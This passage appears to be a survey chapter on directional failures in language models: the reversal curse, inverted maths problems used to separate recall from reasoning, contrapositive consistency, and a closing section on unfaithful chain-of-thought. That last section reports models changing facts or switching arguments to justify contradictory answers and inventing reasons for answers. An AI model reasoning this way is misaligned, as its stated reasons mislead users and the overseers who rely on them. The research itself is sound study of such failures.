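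The model doesn't have to recall any stored facts in this test, so the storage account cannot explain GPT-2's failure. The paper attributes the failure to a copying shortcut, in which the model repeats the name that was in the answer's position in the first sentence. With enough training, models seem to learn to reverse a statement given in the prompt.

### Recall that starts from names

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found an effect that neither a missing rule nor a simple one-way link would predict. They fine-tuned six chat models on the same invented celebrities, some introduced name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and others description first. They then asked open questions in both directions, and the same questions with four options to choose from. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B:

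| Training sentence | Question | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name to description | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description to name | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name to description | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description to name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

Results on the open-ended questions follow the familiar pattern, but the last row is surprising. Given a description, the model produced the right name 86.1% of the time, yet it did little better than chance at picking the same name from four options. The other five models behaved the same way.

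To see how the models reached their answers, Lin and colleagues told four of them to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The facts they wrote mostly began with a name, even when the question had given a description. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When asked to pick the composer from four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the piece and chose him. A model that starts from the names in the options needs a link from name to description, and training on description-first sentences did not create one.

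Lin and colleagues take the success in the name-first rows as evidence that models grasp that the person and the description are the same. The answer options weaken that conclusion, as they did for Calderon and colleagues, because a model can choose correctly using only the forward link from name to description. The description-first rows do rule out the possibility that training left a loose, directionless association between name and description, since the options should then have helped there as well.

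More training did not remove the effect. Multiple-choice accuracy remained at chance even after twenty passes through the description-first data, compared with three in the main experiment. Adding multiple-choice practice about a second group of invented people improved accuracy on questions about that group but not on questions about the first.

### Remedies that train in both directions

If the missing link is the problem, the direct remedy is to add it to the training data. Golovneva and colleagues' reverse training adds a copy of the training text in reverse order. Lampinen and colleagues instead had a language model rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and also draw inferences from the whole collection of documents in its prompt. They then fine-tuned on the enlarged set. On the invented celebrities, this worked about as well as keeping the facts in the prompt, and on some other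 tests it worked better. In effect, the model makes the inference while the text is in its prompt, and training then stores the result.

Other remedies change the training objective. Masked language modelling hides random tokens and trains the model to restore them from the text on both sides. With "Alice" hidden in "Alice's husband is Bob", the model must predict "Alice" from "Bob", the direction that left-to-right training omits. Masked diffusion models generate text on the same principle, starting from a fully hidden passage and filling it in over many steps.

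It seems obvious that this should cure the reversal curse, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out a gap in the reasoning. In training, the blank stands at the start of the sentence and Bob is to its right. In the question "Bob's wife is…", the blank is at the end and Bob is to its left. Practice at the first task need not improve the second. For a one-layer model, the paper closes the gap by splitting the score of Alice at the blank into two factors for each visible token *k*:

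score(Alice) = Σ_k α_k · Y[Alice, k]

The stored part, Y[Alice, Bob], is how strongly the token "Bob" supports the answer "Alice". The attention weight α_k sets how strongly the blank draws on the token *k*. In most modern models, word position affects only α. Training with Alice hidden raises Y[Alice, Bob], and the reversed question uses the same number, provided the blank still gives Bob enough attention when it is on the other side of Bob. The paper proves that if a training step on this stored part lowers the loss with the blank on the left, it also lowers the loss, to first order, with the blank on the right.

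The experiments then changed one factor at a time. In sequences of ten symbols that always had the target letter before its partner, a one-layer diffusion model scored 99.3% in the trained order and 43.1% in reverse, while a left-to-right model scored 99.8% and 0%. The diffusion model used rotary encoding, the usual way of marking word position. Its reverse score dropped to 11.5% with a method that adds the position to the token's own vector, which makes what is stored depend on the token's position. The score rose to 99.8% with a method that only adjusts attention by distance. All three versions of the diffusion model used the same data and objective. Changing how a model marks position does not teach it logic, so this is some of the best evidence that reversal depends on storage and access.

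The pattern held in larger models after fine-tuning in one direction on T-REx, a collection of facts about named entities. Two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, answered 81.5% and 35.0% of the reversed questions, while three left-to-right models answered at most 2.8%. One of the three, Qwen-3.5-4B, is built for reasoning and scored 100% forwards and zero in reverse. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, which left almost no room for a chain of thought, so the zero is a fair measure of direct recall but not of what the model could work out. The theory explains how a model can use a stored link to fill a blank on either side, but not how it learns that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", or when swapping two names would produce a falsehood.

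### Two entries for one fact

In the table Y, support from Bob for Alice and support from Alice for Bob are in different cells. Masking fills the first cell when it hides Alice and the second when it hides Bob. A model could then answer in both directions by storing two separate links, rather than one fact that it can use either way. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether the remedies work this way.

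They compared three ways of training: ordinary next-token prediction, masked language modelling, and a hybrid for left-to-right models that puts a copy of the sentence with gaps before the complete sentence. For each data set, training showed many facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that the relations are reversible. The held-out facts appeared in one order only. Next-token prediction stayed near zero on the reversed questions. The scores of the other two methods on three of the data sets were:

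| Data set | Masked language modelling | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Simple three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The columns do not isolate the effect of the method, because the models also differ. For the last two data sets, masked language modelling used BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters, and the hybrid used the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

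Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without ever hiding the first name, A, so that the model saw A in every example but never had to restore it. Reversal accuracy fell to zero on all three data sets. When they instead never hid B, the model could not complete "A >" with B, even though every training example had shown it that exact sequence.

The models might have learned only that A and B go together. To test this, the researchers gave them false frames, in which the two terms are swapped. After "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model that had learned only the association should complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". The models never did, so the links they learned depend on the direction of the relation.

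The researchers next recorded the models' internal activations at the point where they give their answers, for 20 facts and their reversals. If a model used one stored fact for both directions, the activations for a fact and its reversal should have been closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts. Under both remedies, the activations for a fact and its reversal stayed far apart.

Two distant entries could still be connected by a regular step, just as the word vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in roughly the same way as those for "man" and "woman". To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the activations of each reversal from those of its fact, and trained a probe to distinguish the results from the differences between a fact and some other fact. For the hybrid, the probe could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. For masked language modelling, it mainly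 confused reversals with other facts about the same subject.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that successful training stores two entries, one for each direction. The behavioural evidence is strong, because removing A as a target cut accuracy from as high as 100% to zero. The internal evidence is weaker. It rests on a handful of facts and on the failure to find a connection, and the researchers note that a linear probe would miss one that is regular but nonlinear. The two internal analyses also give conflicting results about which method groups facts by subject more strongly. It is the hybrid when measured by distances, but masked language modelling when measured by the probe. The researchers also concede that masked training could count as generalising in its behaviour, however it stores the facts.

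One possible remedy is to design models that tie the two directions of a fact together. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse* proposes a bilinear representation, which does roughly this. It scores a fact as aᵀMb, where *a* and *b* are the vectors of the two names and M is a matrix for the relation. The same M is used whether the unknown is *a* or *b*.

### The curse as a binding problem

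The title of Boshi Wang and Huan Sun's *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) refers to a question in cognitive science about how a mind or network keeps together the pieces of information that belong to one thing. According to Ma and colleagues, Wang and Sun trace the reversal curse to inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts. Inconsistency would mean that the network represents Alice one way when her name is in the input and another way when her name is the answer. Entanglement would mean that her representation overlaps with those of other people, so that learning about one person disturbs what the network holds about another.

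Some of the results above fit this account. If the network treated "B" as the same concept in the input and in the answer, constant exposure to "B" as an input should have helped it produce "B" as an answer, but in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment it did not. The effect of name length, which Ma and colleagues note that Wang and Sun also observed, fits too. A one-token name is a single unit, while the network has to assemble a three-token name from pieces that other names share.

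The binding account falls between the two views. On this account, too, the failure lies in how the network represents what it has learned. But if a network has no stable representation of a person to which it can attach facts, the problem is broader than one missing link, and adding reversed sentences would reduce the reversal failures without fixing their cause. The problem would also affect any task that requires combining separately learned facts about one person, so researchers can test the account without using reversed questions.

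### What a reversed answer is evidence for

When a model passes the forward question and the in-prompt test but answers the reversed question incorrectly, this indicates that training did not store the fact in a way that lets the model retrieve A from B when asked in that form. The conclusion is limited to that form of question because Lin and colleagues' models did far better on some facts, and far worse on others, when they were given four options.

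A right answer is harder to interpret because the model could have reached it in several ways. The training text may have contained the fact in the other order, the model may have reached the answer through related facts, or a remedy may have made it store the fact a second time. To conclude from a right answer that the model drew the inference during training, a researcher would need to know that training never required it to produce A. When Coda-Forno and colleagues imposed that condition, accuracy was zero.

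## Whether inverted problems separate reasoning from recall

Memorising 21 as the answer to the egg problem doesn't help a model when the question supplies the 21 and asks for the number of boxes. A model that knows how the quantities depend on one another can work in either direction, so one that solves the original but fails the inversion was probably recalling the answer. In *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew this inference from an earlier study in which powerful models struggled with reversed mathematics problems. They took the result to imply that the models might be memorising problems "without genuine comprehension". Inversion also avoids a weakness of reversed facts, which the training text may contain in both orders, because few people publish the egg problem with the number of boxes as the unknown.

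An inverted problem is a different problem, and it can be easier or harder than the original. One problem in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. Finding the answer, 21, takes a little algebra, but recovering the sum from 21 takes only the addition 21 + 23 + 25. Inverting an interest problem can make it harder. Finding that a deposit of 1,000 at 5% interest grows to 1,157.63 in three years takes three multiplications, while recovering the rate takes a cube root. Some inverted problems have no single answer. There are 25 primes below 100, but also 25 below 98, 99 and 101, so the count alone doesn't identify the limit.

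A model's failure on an inverted problem is evidence of recall only if the inverted problem has one answer and is no harder than the original for a solver that works out the answer rather than recalling it.

### Masked numbers in 2023

Jiang and colleagues used inverted problems to check a model's answers rather than to test the model. In the odd-number example, the model answered 23 in 24 of 40 attempts and 21, the correct answer, in the other 16, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong number. They then masked the 69 in the question and, for each candidate answer, asked the model ten times for the masked number. The model returned 69 every time it was given 21 and 75 every time it was given 23. Combining the two sets of votes selects 21. The method works here because the model is better at the inverted question than at the original.

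In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) inverted 1,272 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems. They blanked out the second number in each problem, supplied the original answer and asked for the missing value. GPT-4 solved 92.8% of the originals and 38.6% of the inversions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 10.8%.

Much of that drop came from the wording of the prompt. When GPT-3.5 was told to first rewrite the problem, replacing the blank with *x* and stating the old answer as a fact, its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 36.1%. Rewriting without the *x* raised it only to 19.7%. Deb and colleagues then combined several methods, some of which passed equations to an external solver, and checked each candidate number by putting it back into the original problem to see whether it gave the old answer. This brought GPT-3.5 to 65.3%,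 above its accuracy on the original problems. The solver accounts for some of that last figure, but the first gain came from rewording alone. Since GPT-3.5 could solve about a third of the inverted problems after rewording them, it was not simply reciting the answers to those problems.

Deb and colleagues also read 50 of the problems on which their strongest method failed. The blank could be determined in all 50, but in ten a reader could fill it without using the original problem's answer. One of the ten described octuplets, three quarters of them dressed in purple and a blanked-out fraction in blue. In another, Ian cuts a board once to get a blanked-out number of pieces. Failures on such problems are weak evidence about a model's ability to work backwards, because solving them doesn't require it.

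### How ReverseMath filters its problems

ReverseMath, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, addresses both the awkward wording and the risk of unsolvable blanks. Its program masks a number and adds the old answer but leaves the original question in place, so the text contains two questions. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, rewrites it as an ordinary problem with one question. The same model then verifies the result, which includes checking that the text does not reveal the masked number.

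A problem's wording can leak a masked number in subtle ways. One problem asks in how many ways 7 people can sit at a round table if no two of "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas" may sit together. Masking the 3 doesn't hide it, because a reader can count the names.

When a candidate fails, the program tries again and may go through every number in the problem before stopping. It produced usable inversions for 96 of 100 GSM8K problems, all 100 problems from MATH-500 (a set of competition-style problems), and 28 of 30 from each of two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

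These high yields don't show that the filter is harmless. The program keeps an inversion only if Gemini-3-Flash solves it, so it discards valid inversions that are too hard for that model. It may then invert a different number from the same problem, and the problem still counts as a success. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may reject hard but correct problems. The surviving set probably leans towards inversions that are manageable for a strong model.

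The verifier may also accept problems with several answers. A model asked for the number below which there are 25 primes may well answer 100 because it is round. That matches the masked number, so the item passes unless the verifier detects that 98, 99 and 101 are also correct. Using the same model to write and check problems makes it more likely that both steps miss the other solutions.

### Gains and losses after inversion

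Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every problem ten times, and the score is the average share of correct answers. Besides GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, they used a multilingual set of grade-school problems called MGSM, and AgentCoMa, which mixes arithmetic with common sense. Inversion lowered some scores and raised others:

| Model | Problems | Original | Inverted |
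|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | AgentCoMa | 71.3% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | AIME 2024 | 56.8% | 37.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | GSM8K | 57.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GSM8K | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | AIME 2025 | 16.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 36.8% |

The better models lose far less on inverted GSM8K problems than the 54 points GPT-4 lost in 2023. The two tests are not equivalent, since Deb and colleagues neither rewrote nor filtered their problems in this way, but large losses on inverted grade-school arithmetic are clearly no longer typical.

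The gains on AIME 2025 are hard to reconcile with the idea that inversion exposes recall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that low starting scores and the small number of problems contributed. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because 14 of the 20 models improved, including Mistral-7B, which went from 0% to 7.9%. All the models were tested on the same 28 inversions, so a few easy ones would raise nearly every model's score. An original AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, whereas the answer to an inversion is a number from the problem's text, which is often small or round and so easier for a weak model to guess.

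The losses also need careful interpretation, because some may reflect a limit on reply length rather than weaker reasoning. Zhao and colleagues limited replies to 8,192 tokens on AIME and 4,096 elsewhere. The six models that did worse on inverted AIME 2025 problems all come from families trained to write long chains of thought: Nemotron, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models. Nemotron-32B solved only 54.4% of the original MATH-500 problems, against 79.0% for Gemma3-27B, which suggests that it often reached the limit. If inverted problems take longer to work through, the limit may explain part of its drop on AgentCoMa.

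### Problems that change class

Similar average scores can hide many differences on individual problems. Zhao and colleagues sort the pairs into the four classes described earlier, using each model's majority result on each problem. On MATH-500, average accuracy was 51.7% on the originals and 53.9% on the inversions, yet in 13.5% of cases a model solved the original and failed the inversion. For the average to rise by two points, models must have failed the original and solved the inversion in about 16% of cases. Random variation between samples would produce some cases of each kind.

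When a model solves only the original problem in a pair, it might be relying on recall. Zhao and colleagues measured how much these pairs overlap between models using the Jaccard index, the number of pairs on both models' lists divided by the number on either list. Two models with ten such pairs each, five of them shared, score 5/15, or 0.33. On MATH-500, the average was 0.38 for two models from the same family and 0.18 for two from different families. The difference was also clear on both AIME sets and MGSM, but it was only marginal on AgentCoMa and not statistically significant on GSM8K (0.14 against 0.10).

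Zhao and colleagues argue that if difficulty alone caused these failures, models from different families would fail on the same problems. Shared training data would explain why failures cluster within families, and so would memorised answers passed from a large model to smaller ones trained on its output. But models in a family also share traits unrelated to memorisation, such as the length of their chains of thought. And since a problem counts as a model's failure only if the model solved the original, two models that solve the same originals will tend to have overlapping failures anyway.

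To check difficulty more directly, the researchers scored each inverted problem by the share of models' answers that were wrong. The MATH-500 failures averaged 0.72, compared with about 0.46 for all the inverted MATH-500 problems (average accuracy was 53.9%), so the failures fell mainly on inversions that were hard for most models. That favours the reply that the inverse is a different problem. On AIME 2024 the failures averaged 0.79, no higher than the average for all the inversions there (0.82), so difficulty in this sense can't explain why a model failed on those particular problems.

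### When the old answer comes back

A model that has memorised the egg problem might answer 21 even when the question asks for the number of boxes. Zhao and colleagues call this "answer anchoring". In one case, the answer was 20 for the original problem and −1 for the inverted one. The model calculated 100 − 101 = −1, rejected that result because a number of feet cannot be negative, and gave the original answer using the false equation "100-|-1|=20".

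Models rarely give the original answer to an inverted problem. Across all models, 1.4% of answers to the rewritten GSM8K inversions matched the original answer. The rate was 5.7% for the rule-based versions, which skip the rewriting and so still contain the original question. It was 1.8% for GSM-Symbolic, an older test that changes details such as the numbers but keeps the direction of the question. Zhao and colleagues say that inversion draws models towards the original answer more strongly than GSM-Symbolic does, but their figures support this only for the rule-based versions. In those versions, a model can return the original answer by responding to the first of two questions.

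Every inverted problem states the original answer, so a model that gives that answer may have copied it from the prompt rather than recalled it from training. Changing the numbers would help distinguish copying from recall. Suppose the original problem's answer was 21, and the new inverted version says that Ana buys some boxes of 6 eggs, breaks 3 and has 27 left. The correct answer is 5 boxes. A model that answers 27 has copied from the prompt, while one that answers 21 has probably recalled the original answer from training.

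Zhao and colleagues find the old answer more often on older collections, which models are more likely to have seen in training. The rate is 2.9% on MATH-500, from 2021, compared with 0.4% on AIME 2025 and 0.2% on AgentCoMa. However, the collections differ in more than age. For example, AIME answers can take a thousand possible values, which makes accidental matches less likely.

Models that solved the original problem but failed its inversion rarely gave the original answer. They did so in 1.5% of these failures on MATH-500, and the share was highest, at 3.7%, on the Swahili problems in MGSM. Recall of the final answer therefore explains very few of the failures. This doesn't show that the models were reasoning well, because a model that always applied the rule "multiply the first two numbers, subtract the third" would turn the inverted egg problem into 6 × 3 − 21 = −3, which is wrong but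 isn't the original answer. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence on memorisation "suggestive rather than conclusive", since confirming it would require access to the training data.

### A model that calculates but inverts badly

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained a model on evaluation and inversion problems whose answers it could not have memorised. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the numbers 0 to 10 exist and counting returns to 0 after 10, so 7 + 3 + 10 equals 9 instead of 20. Each problem also gives the eleven numbers new names in random order. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it is given the operations and the result and must find the starting number.

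Take an inversion problem in which someone adds 3 to an unknown number, then adds 1, and gets 3. The researchers taught two ways of solving it:

- Forward: follow the operations in order, collect them into the equation x + 4 = 3, and solve it. The answer is 10, since 10 + 4 = 14, which becomes 3.
- Backward: start from the result and undo the last operation first. 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − 3 = −1, which becomes 10.

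Both methods also work on evaluation problems, though the backward one is less direct. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 2,048 worked solutions to problems of two to five steps, half of them inversion problems. One version of the training set used only forward solutions, another used only backward ones, and a mixed version used one of the two, chosen at random for each problem. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps, rewarding correct final answers.

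| Worked solutions | Evaluation, 2–5 steps | Inversion, 2–5 steps | Both kinds, 6–9 steps, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 100% | 60–65% | about 60% |
| Backward only | 55–60% | about 100% | about 50% |
| Mixed | about 80% over both kinds | about 80% over both kinds | at least 95% |

The forward-only model was calculating its answers, because the problems used random names and it had nothing to recall. It still showed the pattern that is supposed to reveal recall, with near-perfect results on the ordinary problems and much worse results on the inversions. It did worse on the inversions because it had learned a method poorly suited to them, and further reinforcement learning produced essentially no improvement. A gap between original and inverted problems can therefore occur because a model has learned too few methods.

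The mixed model complicates the other half of the claim, that a solver which passes both forms understands the problem in both directions. At first it chose a method roughly at random. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sorted its later solutions by method and found that most of the improvement came from learning to use the forward method on evaluation problems and the backward method on inversions. It passes both forms because it has two procedures and has learned when to use each. Coda-Forno and colleagues' models similarly stored facts as separate entries for each direction.

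This result comes from one small model on an artificial task, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is. It is still a direct counterexample to the inference that a model that fails an inverted problem must have solved the original by recall.

### Training on inverted problems

Training on inverted problems can help a model solve ordinary ones, which suggests that the two have something in common. In *METAMATH*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K problems with extra solutions and rewordings, and it solved 60.6% of the ordinary test problems. Adding inverted problems to the training set raised this to 64.4%. The larger training set doesn't fully explain the gain. In a separate comparison, 20,000 additional solutions to existing problems added 0.1 points and 20,000 rewordings added 0.4, while 20,000 inversions added 2.3 or 2.6, depending on their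 format.

Yu and colleagues conclude that backward questions help models to understand mathematics "without memorization". Their own analysis supports a more modest reading, that backward questions may help because they are one way of adding variety. The gain from each kind of extra data closely followed how much it differed from the data the model already had.

Chen and colleagues had a large model write backward questions and solutions, then trained smaller models on both these and the forward ones. At test time, the smaller models saw only forward questions. Mistral-7B trained this way scored less than two points higher on GSM8K's arithmetic problems than it did with the best alternative training method, but about 21 points higher on questions about dates. The benefit therefore isn't confined to arithmetic.

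Zhao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on 1,000 GSM8K problems plus their inversions with training on the same 1,000 problems duplicated, which holds the amount of data constant. The inversions did better in 17 of 24 combinations of model and test set, but many of the differences are tiny. For example, Llama-3.2-3B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 1.8% to 3.6%, or five more correct replies out of 280. For each test set, the researchers also used scores on that set to choose which saved version of each model to report, so small gains are less trustworthy.

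Training on inverted problems weakens inversion as a test of reasoning. Yu and colleagues published their training set, and about 110,000 of its 395,000 items are inverted problems. Zhang and Xiong, in *BackMATH*, built about 14,000 more by swapping results with conditions. A model that solved inverted problems in 2023 had probably been trained on few of them, but a current model may have been trained on many, so its success may come from the same familiarity that the test was meant to rule out.

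### Turning an implication around

With arithmetic, a good solver can work backwards. With an if-then statement, a good solver often has to refuse to. Logicians distinguish three ways of rearranging "if P, then Q". Here P is "the shop is open" and Q is "it is past nine":

| Form | Statement | Does it follow from the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Original: if P, then Q | If the shop is open, it is past nine | |
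| Converse: if Q, then P | If it is past nine, the shop is open | No |
| Inverse: if not P, then not Q | If the shop is closed, it is not past nine | No |
| Contrapositive: if not Q, then not P | If it is not past nine, the shop is closed | Yes |

The shop's Sunday closing, which showed that the converse does not follow, rules out the inverse in the same way: at noon on a Sunday the shop is closed and it is past nine. The contrapositive does follow, because it excludes exactly the same case as the original statement, an open shop before nine. (The logician's "inverse" is unrelated to an inverted mathematics problem.)

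*CausalSim* (2026) presents models with pairs of hypotheses, A → B and B → A, in nearly the same words. Its Causal Advantage Index measures how much performance differs between the two directions, and a second measure tracks consistency across prompts. Tests of six instruction-tuned models found systematic differences between directions. High accuracy on the forward statements did not guarantee that a model handled the pair correctly.

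Such a difference can have more than one cause. If the forward statements are mostly true and the converses mostly false, a model that labels every statement true would score near 100% on the first and near zero on the second, even though its answers don't depend on direction. To distinguish this bias from a failure of logic, a test also needs false forward statements and true converses.

The contrapositive makes a cleaner test because it has the same correct answer as the original, so giving different answers is a contradiction even if one question is harder. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* includes it in a benchmark of 493 sets of logically related questions and tests 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered single questions with reasonable accuracy but frequently contradicted themselves across a set, for instance by affirming a conditional and denying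 its contrapositive.

In *Flip It and Reverse It*, a Dartmouth undergraduate thesis, Smith (2026) tested four models on decisions in six everyday domains. One transformation reordered the options. The other, which Smith calls a contrapositive-style reverse inference, swapped the premise with the conclusion the model had chosen. Between 46% and 66% of cases were fully consistent, depending on the model. Consistency rose steadily with how likely the link between premise and conclusion seemed, which Smith attributes to models having less training on rare relations.

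Another explanation is that the two transformations do not always preserve meaning, although Smith treats them as if they do. When a link is only probable, a swap can break it, and so can a true contrapositive. In a town where 100 shops open on Mondays, five of them bakeries, and no bakery closes that day, a shop that is open on a Monday is probably not a bakery. The contrapositive, that a bakery is probably closed on Mondays, is false. A model that accepts the first statement and rejects the second is right about the town, but the rule counts it as inconsistent. Weak links allow more of these exceptions than near-certain ones, so some of the inconsistency at the unlikely end may be good judgement. Measuring how much would require cases with known frequencies, so that each direction has its own correct answer.

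## Reversed questions and reasons given after the fact

As with Ana's and Ben's eggs, a model that gives the same answer to "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" contradicts itself, unless X and Y are equal. Logic alone links the two answers, whereas the links in the everyday decisions in Smith's tests may be only probable. If the model writes a chain of thought each time, an observer can compare the two and see how its reasons changed to produce the same answer twice.

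### How the pairs were built and scored

Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs from 29 sets of facts, such as the latitudes of lakes, the lengths of books and the release dates of films. To keep the items obscure, they used only those that GPT-4o rated 5 or lower on a ten-point scale of fame. The two values in a pair had to differ by 5% to 25% of the property's full range, so that the question was hard but had a clear answer.

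If a question is ambiguous, the same answer can be reasonable for both the question and its reverse. A city's area, for example, may or may not include its suburbs. GPT-4o checked whether each question had more than one possible reading and whether the two questions in each pair had opposite answers. The researchers inspected samples by hand and revised this filter five times. The revisions cut the models' measured rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, so many of the apparent contradictions in earlier versions came from flaws in the questions.

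To validate the filter, one of the researchers labelled questions without seeing its decisions. The filter had removed 45 of the 56 questions the researcher labelled ambiguous and 73 of the 344 labelled clear. About 2% of the remaining pairs were still ambiguous.

The study covered 15 models from six developers, plus one model without instruction training as a baseline. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before giving a yes or no. The researchers called a pair unfaithful if it met three criteria:

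1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of that kind (say, which of two books is shorter), the model's answers lean towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points from an even split.
3. The question with the lower accuracy is the one whose correct answer goes against that lean.

Suppose a model answers yes ten times out of ten when yes is correct, and six times out of ten when no is correct. Its accuracies are 100% and 40%, and 16 of its 20 answers are yes. A gap of at least 50 points means that at least 15 of the 20 answers are the same. If a model consistently picks the wrong book as the longer one, it gets both questions wrong, so there is no gap and the pair doesn't count.

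### The river and the salt flat

One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India, at about 23° north, with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina at about 24° south. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash typically compared latitudes and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. The same comparison shows that the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, often arguing that one place can't meaningfully be south of another on a different continent.

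Each argument looks plausible by itself. Someone who really held the view about continents could consistently answer no to both questions, but would then have used that argument both times. The model's standard changes with the order of the places, and its explanations never mention the change, which is the sign of unfaithfulness.

The example also shows that the filter let some debatable questions through. As a further control, Arcuschin and colleagues made 2,650 new pairs in which places compared by latitude had nearly the same longitude, and places compared by longitude had nearly the same latitude. GPT-4o-mini still contradicted itself on 9.06% of them and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 4.72%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and one version of GPT-4o had no unfaithful pairs.

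### How often models contradict themselves

The rates on the main set of pairs vary widely between models:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

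Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that no frontier model is entirely faithful, but the evidence is much weaker for the models with the lowest rates of unfaithfulness than for those with the highest. If 2% of the pairs are ambiguous, that is about 97 pairs. DeepSeek R1 had only 18 unfaithful pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had seven and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking had two, so ambiguity could account for all of these. The researchers argue that ambiguity can't explain their findings, but they compare the 2% only with the three highest rates.

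A model can also have a low rate of unfaithful pairs because it declines to answer some questions. With up to 1,024 tokens of thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one reply without a clear yes or no on 27.1% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, that fell to 6.5%, and its unfaithful pairs rose from two to 12. The researchers read the replies and found that, with the higher limit, the model sometimes invented reasons for an answer it had declined to give with the lower one. Explicitly allowing "N/A" as an answer lowered the rate of unfaithful pairs for four of five models, though GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%.

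Some pairs will meet the criteria by chance. A model that guesses, answering yes 55% of the time, gives at least 15 yeses in 20 answers for about one pair in 18. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore collected 100 responses per question for the unfaithful pairs of the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of a model's pairs still met the criteria. This average weights all eight models equally, including two that had only two and seven pairs and kept them all. When every pair is weighted equally, the figure is about 70%.

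The researchers did not repeat this check on GPT-4o-mini, but chance seems to explain little of its high rate. Chance agreement is more common in small samples, so using five responses per question instead of ten should have raised the rate, but it fell slightly, from 13.7% to 13.1%. The rate also stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the researchers made the model's sampling more or less random.

Changing the thresholds moved the rates by a few points and left the models in the same order. A second, stronger model that relabelled the answers as yes or no agreed with the first 99.3% of the time. But the table for that check gives GPT-4o-mini a rate of 32.3%, far above the main result, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the check is better evidence for the labels than for the rates.

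A more accurate model is not necessarily more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking was about as accurate on these questions as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, but it had four times as many unfaithful pairs.

### What changes between the two answers

Arcuschin and colleagues read 227 unfaithful pairs and found three main patterns. In one, the model changes a fact between the two questions. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered yes both when asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves* and when asked the reverse. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages throughout, but usually gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages when answering the first question and about 600 when answering the second.

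In other pairs the model switches arguments, as with the river and the salt flat. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did this with two Californian ZIP codes. Some of its replies to one question had the numbers rising from west to east, and some of its replies to the other had them rising from east to west. In the third pattern, the model keeps the same reasoning, which supports the right answer, but ends with the wrong yes or no.

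A language model then sorted all the unfaithful pairs by pattern. One pair can show several:

| Model | Changed facts | Switched arguments | Flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.2% | 78.3% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.2% | 44.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.2% | 28.1% | 45.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 14.3% | 7.9% | 93.7% |

The paper describes flipped answers as less prevalent than the other two patterns, but these figures show that they are common. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, they appear in nearly every unfaithful pair. A model that flips its answer writes good reasons for one answer and then gives the opposite one. This is unfaithful because the answer contradicts the written reasoning, but it is not rationalisation, which would mean inventing reasons to support the answer given.

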